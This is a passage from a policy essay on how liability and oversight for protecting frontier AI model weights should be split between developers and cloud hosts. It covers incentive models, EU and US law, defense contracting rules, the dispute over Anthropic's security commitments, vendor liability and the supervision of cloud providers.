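The models also give a reason to doubt that two organizations are safer than one. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding a backup can make a system less reliable, because the people involved rely on each other. In the total-effort example, one company that bore the whole loss would spend 27.3 and leave a 0.28 percent chance of theft, while two companies that each bore half would leave a 0.4 percent chance. A second company therefore doesn't simply add its protection to the first's, though dividing duties can still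 help when the host's safeguards do something the developer's cannot.

### When other people suffer too

The thief may do more harm to other people than to the developer. For instance, a state could use a stolen model for cyberattacks. Suppose the theft costs outsiders a further 30,000, for a total loss of 40,000. With separate routes, each company should spend 39, and the total cost to society is 158. But if their contract covers only the developer's loss of 10,000, each will spend only 19, even if the contract is perfect, and the total cost to society rises to 198. With the provider's cap of 100, that cost is 900.

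The companies have no financial reason to fix this between themselves, because neither pays for the additional harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly notes that, with AI products, contracts divide losses between the companies but do nothing for the person harmed. A fine or a duty to compensate outsiders would give the companies more to lose and, unlike the fine in Holmström's solution, would correspond to a real loss.

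The outsiders may include other customers of the same host. In South Korea in 2013, attackers used the update system of the security company AhnLab to spread malicious software to its clients. Hui and colleagues show that when one client's breach harms others, each client puts too little effort into security even if it gets no compensation, because it ignores the harm to the other clients. A provider that had to compensate all its clients in full would take that harm into account.

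### Reputation, repeated dealing and monitoring

These models leave out much of what might keep a host careful. A cloud company that let a foreign state steal a model could lose other customers, including governments. If the provider in the separate-routes example expected to lose 5,000 in business on top of its capped liability of 100, it would spend 13.3 instead of 1. A host that owns shares in the developer also has more at stake than its contractual liability. So a cap alone does not prove that a host is careless. But damage to a host's reputation depends on customers learning about the theft and blaming the right company, which raises the same problem of proof as a rule based on the thief's route.

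Customers might also reward good security before anything goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes an AI company that supplies its model to other businesses and bears none of the cost of accidents, yet still invests in safety to increase its profits. The company invests before negotiating its fee, so the buyers know what they are paying for. A developer choosing a host usually knows much less about the security it is buying.

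Repeated dealing can also help. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), a study of professional cycling, treats repeated dealing as an alternative to Holmström's outsider when hidden effort is the only problem. In a later paper, *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (1988), Cooper and Ross found that a warranty covering two periods can sometimes produce the fully efficient result. Anthropic and Amazon have a long agreement, which gives them reason to protect the relationship. But Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon weaken any threat to leave, and a partner can punish poor security only after noticing it, when the weights may already have been stolen.

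Monitoring addresses the problem more directly by making each company's effort visible. *Joint Production in Teams* works out how many separate results a team must measure to get efficient effort without an outsider. For two companies that each make one kind of effort, the number is generally more than two. Whether a theft has happened is only one result, and the companies usually learn it late. Test break-ins and records of how quickly each company repairs known flaws would provide more. A developer with several hosts could also run the same tests on all of them and compare the results. Holmström's 1981 working paper shows that comparing agents is valuable for the information it produces, and that competition in itself adds nothing.

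*Outsourcing Information Security*, by Cezar and colleagues, found that when a client hires one provider both to prevent breaches and to detect them, the provider has a significant disincentive to look for breaches. Bedrock resembles this arrangement because AWS both guards the weights and holds the logs. Hiring a separate company for detection reduces the problem but creates new conflicts between the parties' interests.

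Audits and mandatory standards work on the same principle. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) found that a mandatory requirement makes a provider work harder but also encourages it to take on more clients, which may increase the risks they share.

When one company owns both the model and the data centers, as Google does, the security duty is not split between companies. Holmström (1999) argues in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that a chief executive who controls a company's physical assets can set the incentives of everyone who works with them. Google's data center staff can still slack off unnoticed, but Google can monitor them and change their pay without negotiating with another company.

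### Little evidence from practice

Researchers have tested parts of the theory in laboratory experiments. *Double Moral Hazard* covers warranties, and *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* covers how people's effort affects the reliability of a system. Neither deals with contracts between a cloud company and its customer. Lee and colleagues describe their own work as prescriptive, meaning it sets out what a good contract would do.

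The security-contract models also simplify the attacker, which matters when the attacker is a state. Hui and colleagues assume a fixed rate of attack and leave strategic hackers for later research. Varian briefly considers an attacker that chooses its own effort, and concludes that the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake. A state that badly wants a model will not give up easily, and a cap on the provider's liability reduces what the provider has at stake.

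Hui and colleagues' survey of contracts is the closest thing to market evidence. Most of the eight providers make at least some compensation depend on the client having done its part, as it should in theory. But the amounts are usually a fraction of the client's fee. CenturyLink refunds two days' charges, BT refunds at most half a month's, and even IBM's premium service pays no more than $50,000 a month. In the models, payments that small would give the provider almost no reason to make an effort. Either providers make an effort mainly to protect their reputations and keep customers, or they do less than they should. We can't tell which from the survey, because it covers what the contracts promise and not how hard anyone worked.

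## The case that the developer should answer for the whole

The contracts that Hui and colleagues surveyed show how little a security provider may owe its client after a breach. Another approach is to make the developer guarantee the model's protection wherever a copy sits. The developer would then have to get what it needs from a host by contract or put the model somewhere else. The developer is a good choice for this role because it knows what the model can do, decides which hosts receive the weights, and, when it uses six hosts, is the only company that can keep track of every copy. A regulator would also have only one company to question and fine.

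### Laws that name only the developer

The European Union's AI Act comes close to writing this view into law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider of such a model must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The "provider" is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name, so the duty falls on Anthropic or OpenAI for their models, and on Amazon only for the models it develops itself.

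Article 55 makes no exception for rented machines, so a developer has to ensure the security of buildings that it doesn't own and can't enter at will. If it fails, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act gives the developer no matching power over its host. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 25 addresses this problem by requiring companies that supply tools or services to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information, access and help it needs to comply. The hosts of general-purpose models have no such obligation.

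The Act doesn't define "adequate". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to name the attackers that its protections should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects. A developer that expects attacks from an intelligence service should therefore name it, but the Code doesn't require SL4 or any other fixed level of security.

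An appendix to the chapter lists measures for protecting weights. The developer should keep a register of every device and location that stores them, restrict physical access to data centers, and have those sites inspected regularly for unauthorized people and devices. On rented machines, only the host can restrict access and inspect the sites, or let someone else do so. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, so a developer whose host refuses inspections would probably rely on the host's audit reports.

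American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train frontier models, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, but a company must follow what it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company must report the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by an intelligence service might never have to be reported.

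New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on large developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections for models "within the large developer's control", which left it unclear whether the duties covered a copy that only the host can access, such as one on Bedrock. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Neither state requires the host to protect another company's weights. A host's staff could count as "external parties" under California's law, and the developer would then have to describe how it secures the weights against them too. The developer could satisfy the law with a vague description.

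### How defense contractors answer for their clouds

American defense contractors have worked under a more demanding version of this rule for about a decade. The Defense Department puts a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, into nearly all its contracts except those for off-the-shelf goods. The clause protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon. The contractor must follow the 110 federal security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 on its own systems. To store the information with an outside cloud provider, it must "require and ensure" that the provider meets FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent.

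The provider must also comply with the clause's rules on reporting breaches, preserving evidence and giving the department access for a forensic investigation. In a practice called flow-down, the contractor passes the clause on to any subcontractor that handles the information, and the subcontractor passes it on to its own subcontractors.

A contractor can "require" security by putting a sentence in its agreement with the cloud provider, but to "ensure" security it has to check that the provider complies. A Defense Department memorandum of December 2023 explains how to do this when a cloud service has no FedRAMP authorization of its own. An independent assessor has to find that the service meets every requirement of the FedRAMP Moderate standard, and the contractor has to check the evidence. The contractor also has to report any break-in at the service to the department.

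For years, the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025, adds checks. Depending on the contract, a company that handles this kind of information either assesses itself against the 110 requirements or hires an outside assessor. One of the company's senior officials must also affirm every year that it still complies. The assessment covers the company's use of the cloud, including a document that shows which requirements the provider meets and which the company must meet. Under CMMC, the contractor and its cloud provider still divide the tasks according to the shared responsibility model, but the contractor answers to the government for all of them.

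In March 2025, the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government about its security. It admitted that for more than four years it had used another company to host its email without requiring and ensuring that the host met the Moderate standard. The settlement also covered failings in MORSECORP's own systems, so we can't tell how much it would have paid for the email alone. The government did not have to prove that anything had been stolen, which avoids the problem of tracing a thief's route.

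The defense rule also shows how weak customers can get concessions from a strong supplier. Few defense contractors could persuade Microsoft to change its terms on their own. But tens of thousands of companies needed the same commitments, and Microsoft now sells a separate version of its office software, GCC High, that includes them. There are far fewer frontier developers, though each spends much more. If the EU required every frontier developer to get inspection rights from its hosts, a host that refused would risk losing all of them as customers.

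The precedent is weaker on the level of security, since meeting FedRAMP's Moderate standard doesn't show that a provider could resist an intelligence service. The Defense Department also chooses which standards its contractors must meet, checks compliance and can stop buying from a contractor that fails. A developer that sells to the public has no customer with both that knowledge and that power.

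### Anthropic's promise about its hosts

Anthropic voluntarily accepted a duty of this kind in its policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, though it hadn't established that it was.

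Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes the text of the policy then in force, which required the company to document how its models would meet the standard for preventing misuse even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The standard for protecting weights had a matching item. Anthropic responded that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and listed nine, including audit logs, penetration tests, separation from other systems and protection against insider threats. This amounts to flow-down, but Anthropic didn't explain how it checks that partners comply or what happens if one doesn't.

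Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and states that use broad, untargeted methods. The promise excluded state programs that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities.

The policy also excluded some insiders. Until May 2025, these were only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amendment that month excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes this change as a minor revision to a footnote.

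In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking its promise to resist corporate espionage teams. The promise had no stated exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights were probably in many ordinary data centers. Habryka assumed that weights are no safer than the computers they run on. An espionage team with a senior executive's backing would have physical access to those computers, and he doubted that Anthropic could keep such a team from getting the weights.

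He didn't think that a theft by a host was likely, or that Anthropic had been very reckless. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He had no data behind either number. His main complaint was that the written policy didn't match the actual arrangements.

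Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including its partners' clouds, and made no exceptions for them. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him briefly that the May amendment dealt with his concerns.

### Who counts as an insider

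Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued instead that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario, because the May amendment had excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI capability.

Habryka objected that an insider is someone who works for Anthropic, and that handing weights to another company doesn't turn its staff into insiders. He guessed that Karnofsky's reading would exclude roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought that most of the people excluded worked at Anthropic.

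The disagreement was partly about the word "authorized". A technician may be allowed to work on a server without being allowed to touch the weights stored on it. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems, which would include this technician if people outside Anthropic can be insiders. But Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

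That clarification revived much of Habryka's complaint. If Anthropic's promise excludes only people with authorized access to the weights, the technician is an attacker whom Anthropic promised to resist. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people. He added that the judgment was not his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners. Habryka still thought this protection unlikely, and neither of them could offer evidence that an outsider could check. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro hardware as a barrier to Amazon's own staff, which raises the separate question of whether technology can shut out a host.

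Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May amendment by citing the small number of employees who might be capable of theft. Karnofsky has a stronger point about the risk. He was mainly worried about terrorists getting help from a model, and a theft by Microsoft would do little to help them.

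An intelligence service could recruit someone at a host. Anthropic had not promised to stop such an attack, whether or not the recruit counts as an insider, because its policy excluded both state-compromised insiders and any state program that targeted Anthropic specifically.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer includes the clause about partners' environments. The company found lists of required controls too rigid and now commits more generally to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. A designated officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

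Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt security close to RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of leading research teams. It says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. For models that could automate research, it adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Google and Microsoft could host a rival's model without counting as threats to it.

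Karnofsky had said he would push for a clearer definition of insiders, but Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 doesn't include one. Anthropic still promises protection against corporate espionage but not against insiders with access to systems that process weights, and it doesn't say whether a host's staff can be insiders. The report lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure among the places where Claude runs.

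The report describes ten security controls, and several of them govern Anthropic's own people and devices. A second employee has to approve access to weights, for instance, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold them. Under another control, Anthropic forbids writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, but it relies on the host's policy software to enforce that rule.

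*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's next report, describes the company's admission that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security varies in maturity. The company removed caveats about six of its ten controls from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those caveats concern the hosts.

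California's law could make promises like these more binding. Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary, and the company says it handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. If a developer put a clause about partners' environments into its SB 53 framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty when the developer broke it. That risk also gives the developer a reason to leave such a clause out.

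### Can a developer inspect its host, or bargain with it?

A developer can't guarantee a host's security unless it can check it. Amazon lets customers run penetration tests on the systems they rent, but not on the infrastructure underneath, which the developer most needs to know about. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had camera feeds or tamper-proof entry records for every machine that held Claude's weights. Even if it did, he argued, it would have to trust the host about where the machines were and what the cameras covered. He was guessing about Anthropic's arrangements, but a dishonest host would control much of the evidence against it.

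An honest host with weak security is easier to inspect. The developer could visit data centers, interview staff, review incident reports and hire testers to attack a section set aside for its own machines. It would need the host's permission for this, and the host has reasons to refuse, such as other customers' privacy and the cost of letting many clients do the same. Inspections would probably be easier to arrange in the buildings Anthropic plans to lease for its own use.

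Whether a developer can get that permission depends on its bargaining power. A company that spends as much as Anthropic can presumably negotiate security terms that an ordinary customer could not. Its position is strongest before it signs, because once it has committed to minimum payments, as it has with Amazon, leaving over poor security means paying both the old host and a new one. The short notice period in its original SpaceX agreements makes leaving easier, but SpaceX can also use it to resist an expensive demand.

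Competition between hosts should help, since Anthropic has six and could favor the most careful. But it has been buying capacity from small cloud companies and even a direct rival, which suggests it can't be very selective. A developer with less revenue would have even less choice.

If the developer cannot check its host or bargain with it, making the developer answer for everything can leave the model poorly protected. In the earlier example with separate routes for the thief, the host spent nothing on security when the developer bore the whole loss. The developer can avoid this only by passing enough of the duty on to the host and enforcing it. The defense rule makes contractors try to do so and names a specific standard they can demand of the host. Article 55 also gives developers a reason to try, but it names no specific standard for them to hold the host to.

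A developer that fails to persuade a host can still decide which models to put there. Anthropic's special versions of Claude for national security work, for example, run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and their users need security clearances. Anthropic could likewise keep its most capable commercial models off the hosts it trusts least. But it treats its computing capacity as a single pool for all its work, so each host it ruled out would leave fewer chips for the models that need them most.

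## The case for moving liability onto software and cloud vendors

If the law made cloud hosts liable, an AI developer could recover its loss after a theft even if it could not inspect its host or negotiate better terms. Some lawyers and security researchers want such a law to cover all software and cloud vendors. Vendors would pay for losses caused by their poor security, even if their contracts said otherwise. A developer's vendors include its cloud provider and companies such as Nvidia, whose software runs on the provider's machines.

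### Whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Take a flaw in the software that keeps tenants apart on a provider's servers. If the provider can fix it for $2 million, while each of 1,000 customers would have to spend $50,000 to protect itself some other way, the same protection costs either $2 million or $50 million. (These figures are invented.)

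Customers can't in practice pool their money to pay for the fix, because they can't see the code, don't know about the flaw and have signed the provider's standard terms. The Biden administration made a similar argument in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). It said that software makers use their market position to disclaim all liability by contract, which leaves them less reason to test their products. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is most able to prevent harm, not with users or the programmers who write open-source components.

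Which party could prevent a theft of weights most cheaply depends on how the thief got in. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let a program escape the container meant to isolate it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, flaws of this kind affect customers whichever cloud they use, so Nvidia could prevent the harm more cheaply than any host. If the thief used a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the developer was best placed to prevent the theft. Calabresi's principle therefore leads back to the rule that each company pays for thefts through its own route, which is difficult to apply because the route is difficult to prove.

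The market-power argument is weaker for a developer as large as Anthropic, which can presumably negotiate its terms. If such a developer and its host agree that the developer will bear the loss, a court or legislature needs a reason to override their agreement. Harm to outsiders is a better reason than market power, because neither company takes that harm into account when it negotiates.

### The law that Congress did not pass

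The 2023 strategy called for a statute that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability. It would set a standard of care, stricter for high-risk uses, and a safe harbor shielding companies that followed approved practices from liability. The White House planned to base these practices partly on the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommendations from NIST, the federal standards institute. In *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, Schneier (2023) welcomed the idea, which he had advocated since at least 2003, but warned that the hard part of securing cloud infrastructure is deciding what security requires technically, who pays for it and who checks it.

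Congress passed no such statute. The administration relied instead on persuasion and on the government's power as a customer. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, did most of the persuading through a campaign called Secure by Design. Its guidance, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design*, asks manufacturers to work out who might attack a product and to build in several layers of defense. In May 2024, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a related voluntary pledge that was not legally binding.

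The purchasing rules grew out of a theft by Russian intelligence. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian agents had hidden a back door in a software update from SolarWinds, and that the update had reached federal agencies. President Biden ordered new rules in 2021, and from 2024 companies that sold software to the government had to sign a form attesting that they followed certain practices from NIST's framework. A false attestation could expose the vendor to the kind of fraud claim that MORSECORP settled.

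Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, supports vendor liability but considers the attestation form weak. The form covered how a company develops software but not whether the software is safe, and it required some measures only "to the extent practicable". He proposes that vendors instead attest that their products lack particular well-known weaknesses, such as default passwords, and pay if a product has one that an available technique would have eliminated.

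### What the Trump administration kept

The Trump administration reversed this approach. It first withdrew a plan to write the attestation form into the general procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In January 2026, White House budget director Vought ended the mandate itself. His *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and made the head of each agency responsible for the security of what the agency buys. The 2023 strategy had wanted to move that responsibility away from buyers.

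Agencies may still use the form and NIST's framework, and they must keep an inventory of their software and hardware. They may also require a vendor to provide a list of its software's components on request. Vought adds that a cloud platform's list should cover the running environment. A developer could usefully ask its host for such a list. The administration also kept the CMMC program for defense contractors, which it had started in its first term.

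The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, promises to "address liability" in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation. It doesn't specify whose liability or whether to increase or reduce it, but the context suggests protecting companies more than exposing them to new claims. Mayer Brown (2026) also reads the strategy as a departure from the plan to shift liability to software developers. The administration promises to secure the data centers and models behind American AI, but doesn't assign the cost to developers or hosts.

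### Why vendors seldom pay under American law

Without a statute, a developer that sues its host has to rely on its contract or on tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. The contract usually excludes or limits the host's liability, and courts generally enforce such terms between large companies. Tort claims are also limited, because most courts apply the economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial harm in many situations, especially where the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract.

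The leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), concerned ship turbines that broke down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court refused to let the companies that had chartered the ships recover repair costs and lost income in tort, reasoning that contract law should govern when a product only fails to meet its buyer's expectations. The ruling applied maritime law, but many state courts follow similar reasoning.

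The economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm, works against a developer whose weights are stolen, because the thief makes a copy and leaves the original undamaged. The developer loses its lead over competitors and the income that goes with it. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied the rule to banks whose customers' card data had been stolen from the grocery chain Schnucks, and refused to let them recover the cost of replacing cards and reimbursing fraud from the chain. The rule varies by state, however. In the same year Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of a hospital group sue their employer over stolen personal data, because it found that the employer owed them a duty of care independent of any contract.

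Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, but American courts have traditionally limited it to tangible goods. A managed model service looks like a service, but bare metal hosting looks more like renting out a machine, and commercial lessors can face product liability. Some courts are extending product liability to software, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim to proceed that treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product. Even so, product liability would be of little help to a developer, because it mainly covers injury to people and damage to other property, and the economic loss rule applies here too.

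### The European directive

The European Union has gone much further in making software vendors liable, but for a different group of victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date corrected from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany published its law in October, and several other countries were likely to be late.

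A developer whose weights were stolen could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. Even if companies could claim, the theft would not be a covered loss. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Weights are professional data, and copying them does not destroy them. The directive expressly distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data, and pure economic loss does not trigger liability.

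Someone injured by an attack that used the stolen model might have a claim, but it would be difficult, and no court has tested one like it. If the model was unreleased, the developer could argue that it never put the model on the market, which is a defense under the directive. The flaw that let the thief in might make the host's software a defective product, but the directive does not apply to services as such, so it probably would not cover failures by guards or technicians. The victim would also have to connect a flaw in a data center to an injury somewhere else, possibly years later.

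The directive is more useful as a model for a law that would protect developers. Under the directive, a vendor cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and it owes just as much if a hacker exploited the flaw. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than by what the vendor knew or what its competitors usually did.

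Courts can also order the vendor to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German law extends disclosure to third parties such as software and service providers, but it protects trade secrets and does not presume a defect when a third party refuses. Similar powers would help a developer find out how a thief got in.

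Britain may follow. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission's final report is not due until late 2027.

### Whom a safe harbor would excuse

An American liability statute would probably include a safe harbor for vendors that meet a set security standard, and how demanding that standard is would determine whether the statute matters when the thief is a state. Negligence law already has a way to adjust the required care to the stakes. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that test, a host should be willing to spend up to $10 million a year on a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a $10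 billion theft by a tenth of a percentage point. The same reduction would justify spending only $1,000 a year to protect a shop's website worth $1 million.

A safe harbor based on ordinary industry practice removes this adjustment. A host that followed the approved practices would owe nothing, whether it held a shop's website or a frontier model. Hand had also ruled that a whole industry's habits can be too lax, in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but he still held the owner liable for not having them. Under a safe harbor set at common practice, a developer could not argue that the hosting industry's habits were too lax.

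The earlier example with separate routes shows the effect. Suppose the provider pays the whole loss from a theft through its route if it spends less than the safe harbor requires, and nothing if it meets the requirement. The developer bears every other loss. Amounts are again in millions of dollars a year.

| Rule for the provider | Provider spends | Yearly chance of theft through the provider | Total cost |
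|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor at the efficient level | 19 | 0.2% | 78 |
| Safe harbor at 9 | 9 | 0.4% | 88 |
| Safe harbor at 3 | 3 | 1% | 142 |
| No statute, liability capped at 100 | 1 | 2% | 240 |

Even a lenient safe harbor improves on the cap, because a careless provider now has a lot to lose. But it gives a provider no reason to exceed the required level. If fear of losing business already made a provider spend 13, a safe harbor that requires 9 would not change its behavior.

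In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the industry group SAFECode, Lipner believes that almost any company with a mature software security program meets NIST's framework. If the safe harbor used that framework, hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft would probably qualify from the first day. A host that qualified would owe nothing even if an intelligence service stole a model because the host had omitted a precaution worth its cost. The statute would mainly benefit customers of less careful vendors.

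NIST's framework also fits a host poorly, because it covers how a company writes software, protects its code and responds to flaws. A provider could follow all of it and still fail to screen a technician or search a rack for a hidden device. Ohio has used broader standards since 2018, when it gave companies that follow a recognized security program a defense against certain lawsuits over stolen personal data. The programs it recognizes include FedRAMP and the ISO 27000 standards, but neither measures whether a host could withstand an attack by a state.

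A better design would use the 2023 proposal's call for higher standards in high-risk cases. Congress could define hosting frontier weights as such a case and grant the safe harbor only to hosts that met something like RAND's SL4. Hosts would object that no auditor certifies SL4 and that experts disagree about what it requires. A partial answer is to hold a hyperscaler to the security it considers necessary for its own models of similar ability. Google DeepMind's framework could serve as the benchmark, although it recommends SL4 in only one case.

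### Cost, innovation and attackers nobody could stop

Companies object that liability would cost too much. A small cloud company could not pay for a $10 billion theft, and its insurer might refuse to cover one. Hosts might raise their prices or decline to hold the most valuable models. Proponents can answer that someone bears the loss from a theft with or without liability, and that a higher price for hosting a riskier model gives the developer accurate information about the risk. The 2023 strategy also raised the possibility of federal insurance for catastrophic cyberattacks, but if the government paid for the worst thefts, hosts would again have less reason to prevent them.

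The objection about innovation has had more political success. Morrison Foerster's *The Biden Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift* warned that companies with few resources might stop experimenting if they faced "potentially massive liability". In August 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). European lawmakers are divided over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member of the European Parliament dismissed the innovation argument, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

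Dempsey replies in more detail, arguing that large vendors innovate in features and neglect security, so the same mistakes recur. Of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness on a widely used list for 2024, 21 had also been on the 2023 list. Many serious flaws come from older programming languages that let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. Google found no flaws of this kind in the 1.5 million lines of Android 13 that it wrote in Rust, a newer language. But Dempsey concedes that rewriting all the old code is impractical, so a fair rule would have to treat new code differently from old. Cairncross's point about speed supports a general duty of care, which doesn't have to name a technique, more than it supports having no rule.

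The remaining objection is that no private company can be expected to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The Trump White House has similarly said that companies should not have to face military and intelligence adversaries alone. The objection seems right for the most elaborate operations, and a negligence rule would already excuse a host if no reasonable precaution would have stopped the thief.

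But states often use ordinary weaknesses. According to Dempsey, Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into American telephone networks, apparently through the carriers' own poor security practices and products. Less capable attackers could also carry out most of the attacks on RAND's list, and liability could encourage hosts to block many of them. A determined intelligence service could still use the harder attacks, but they are slower and riskier, and it could use them against fewer targets. So a court shouldn't excuse a host just because the attacker was a state, but should ask which precaution failed and what it would have cost.

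To answer that, the court would need evidence that cloud companies rarely publish. The Atlantic Council says providers do not fully disclose flaws that they can fix without any action by the customer. In 2024, Microsoft and Google agreed to give public identifiers to critical flaws in their clouds, but each company decides for itself which flaws are critical. A flaw without an identifier can't appear in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is a problem for Dempsey's proposal in particular, because he would require vendors to promise, among other things, that their products contain no known exploited flaws. The federal board that investigated a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud might have supplied some evidence about later cases, but the administration dissolved it in early 2025.

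## The case for supervising cloud providers directly, as finance does

A supervisor can examine a host's security before anything goes wrong, whereas a court examines it only after a loss, when the host holds most of the evidence. Financial regulators already supervise several of the companies that host frontier models, because banks, like AI developers, depend on a cloud provider's security but can't inspect it properly themselves. The case for supervision is that one public examiner can do that inspection on behalf of all the provider's customers.

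One argument for direct supervision is that it requires fewer inspections. If five developers each rented from the same six hosts, they would need thirty inspections to check every host themselves. A regulator would need six, and could compare the results. A host can also refuse a customer more easily than a regulator. And a regulator that finds a neglected server can require the host to fix it without proving that a thief used it. Liability, or a fine paid to an outsider after a theft, works only if someone notices the theft.

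### The European Union's list of critical providers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much harm a large failure at the supplier would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A supplier judged critical has six weeks to object.

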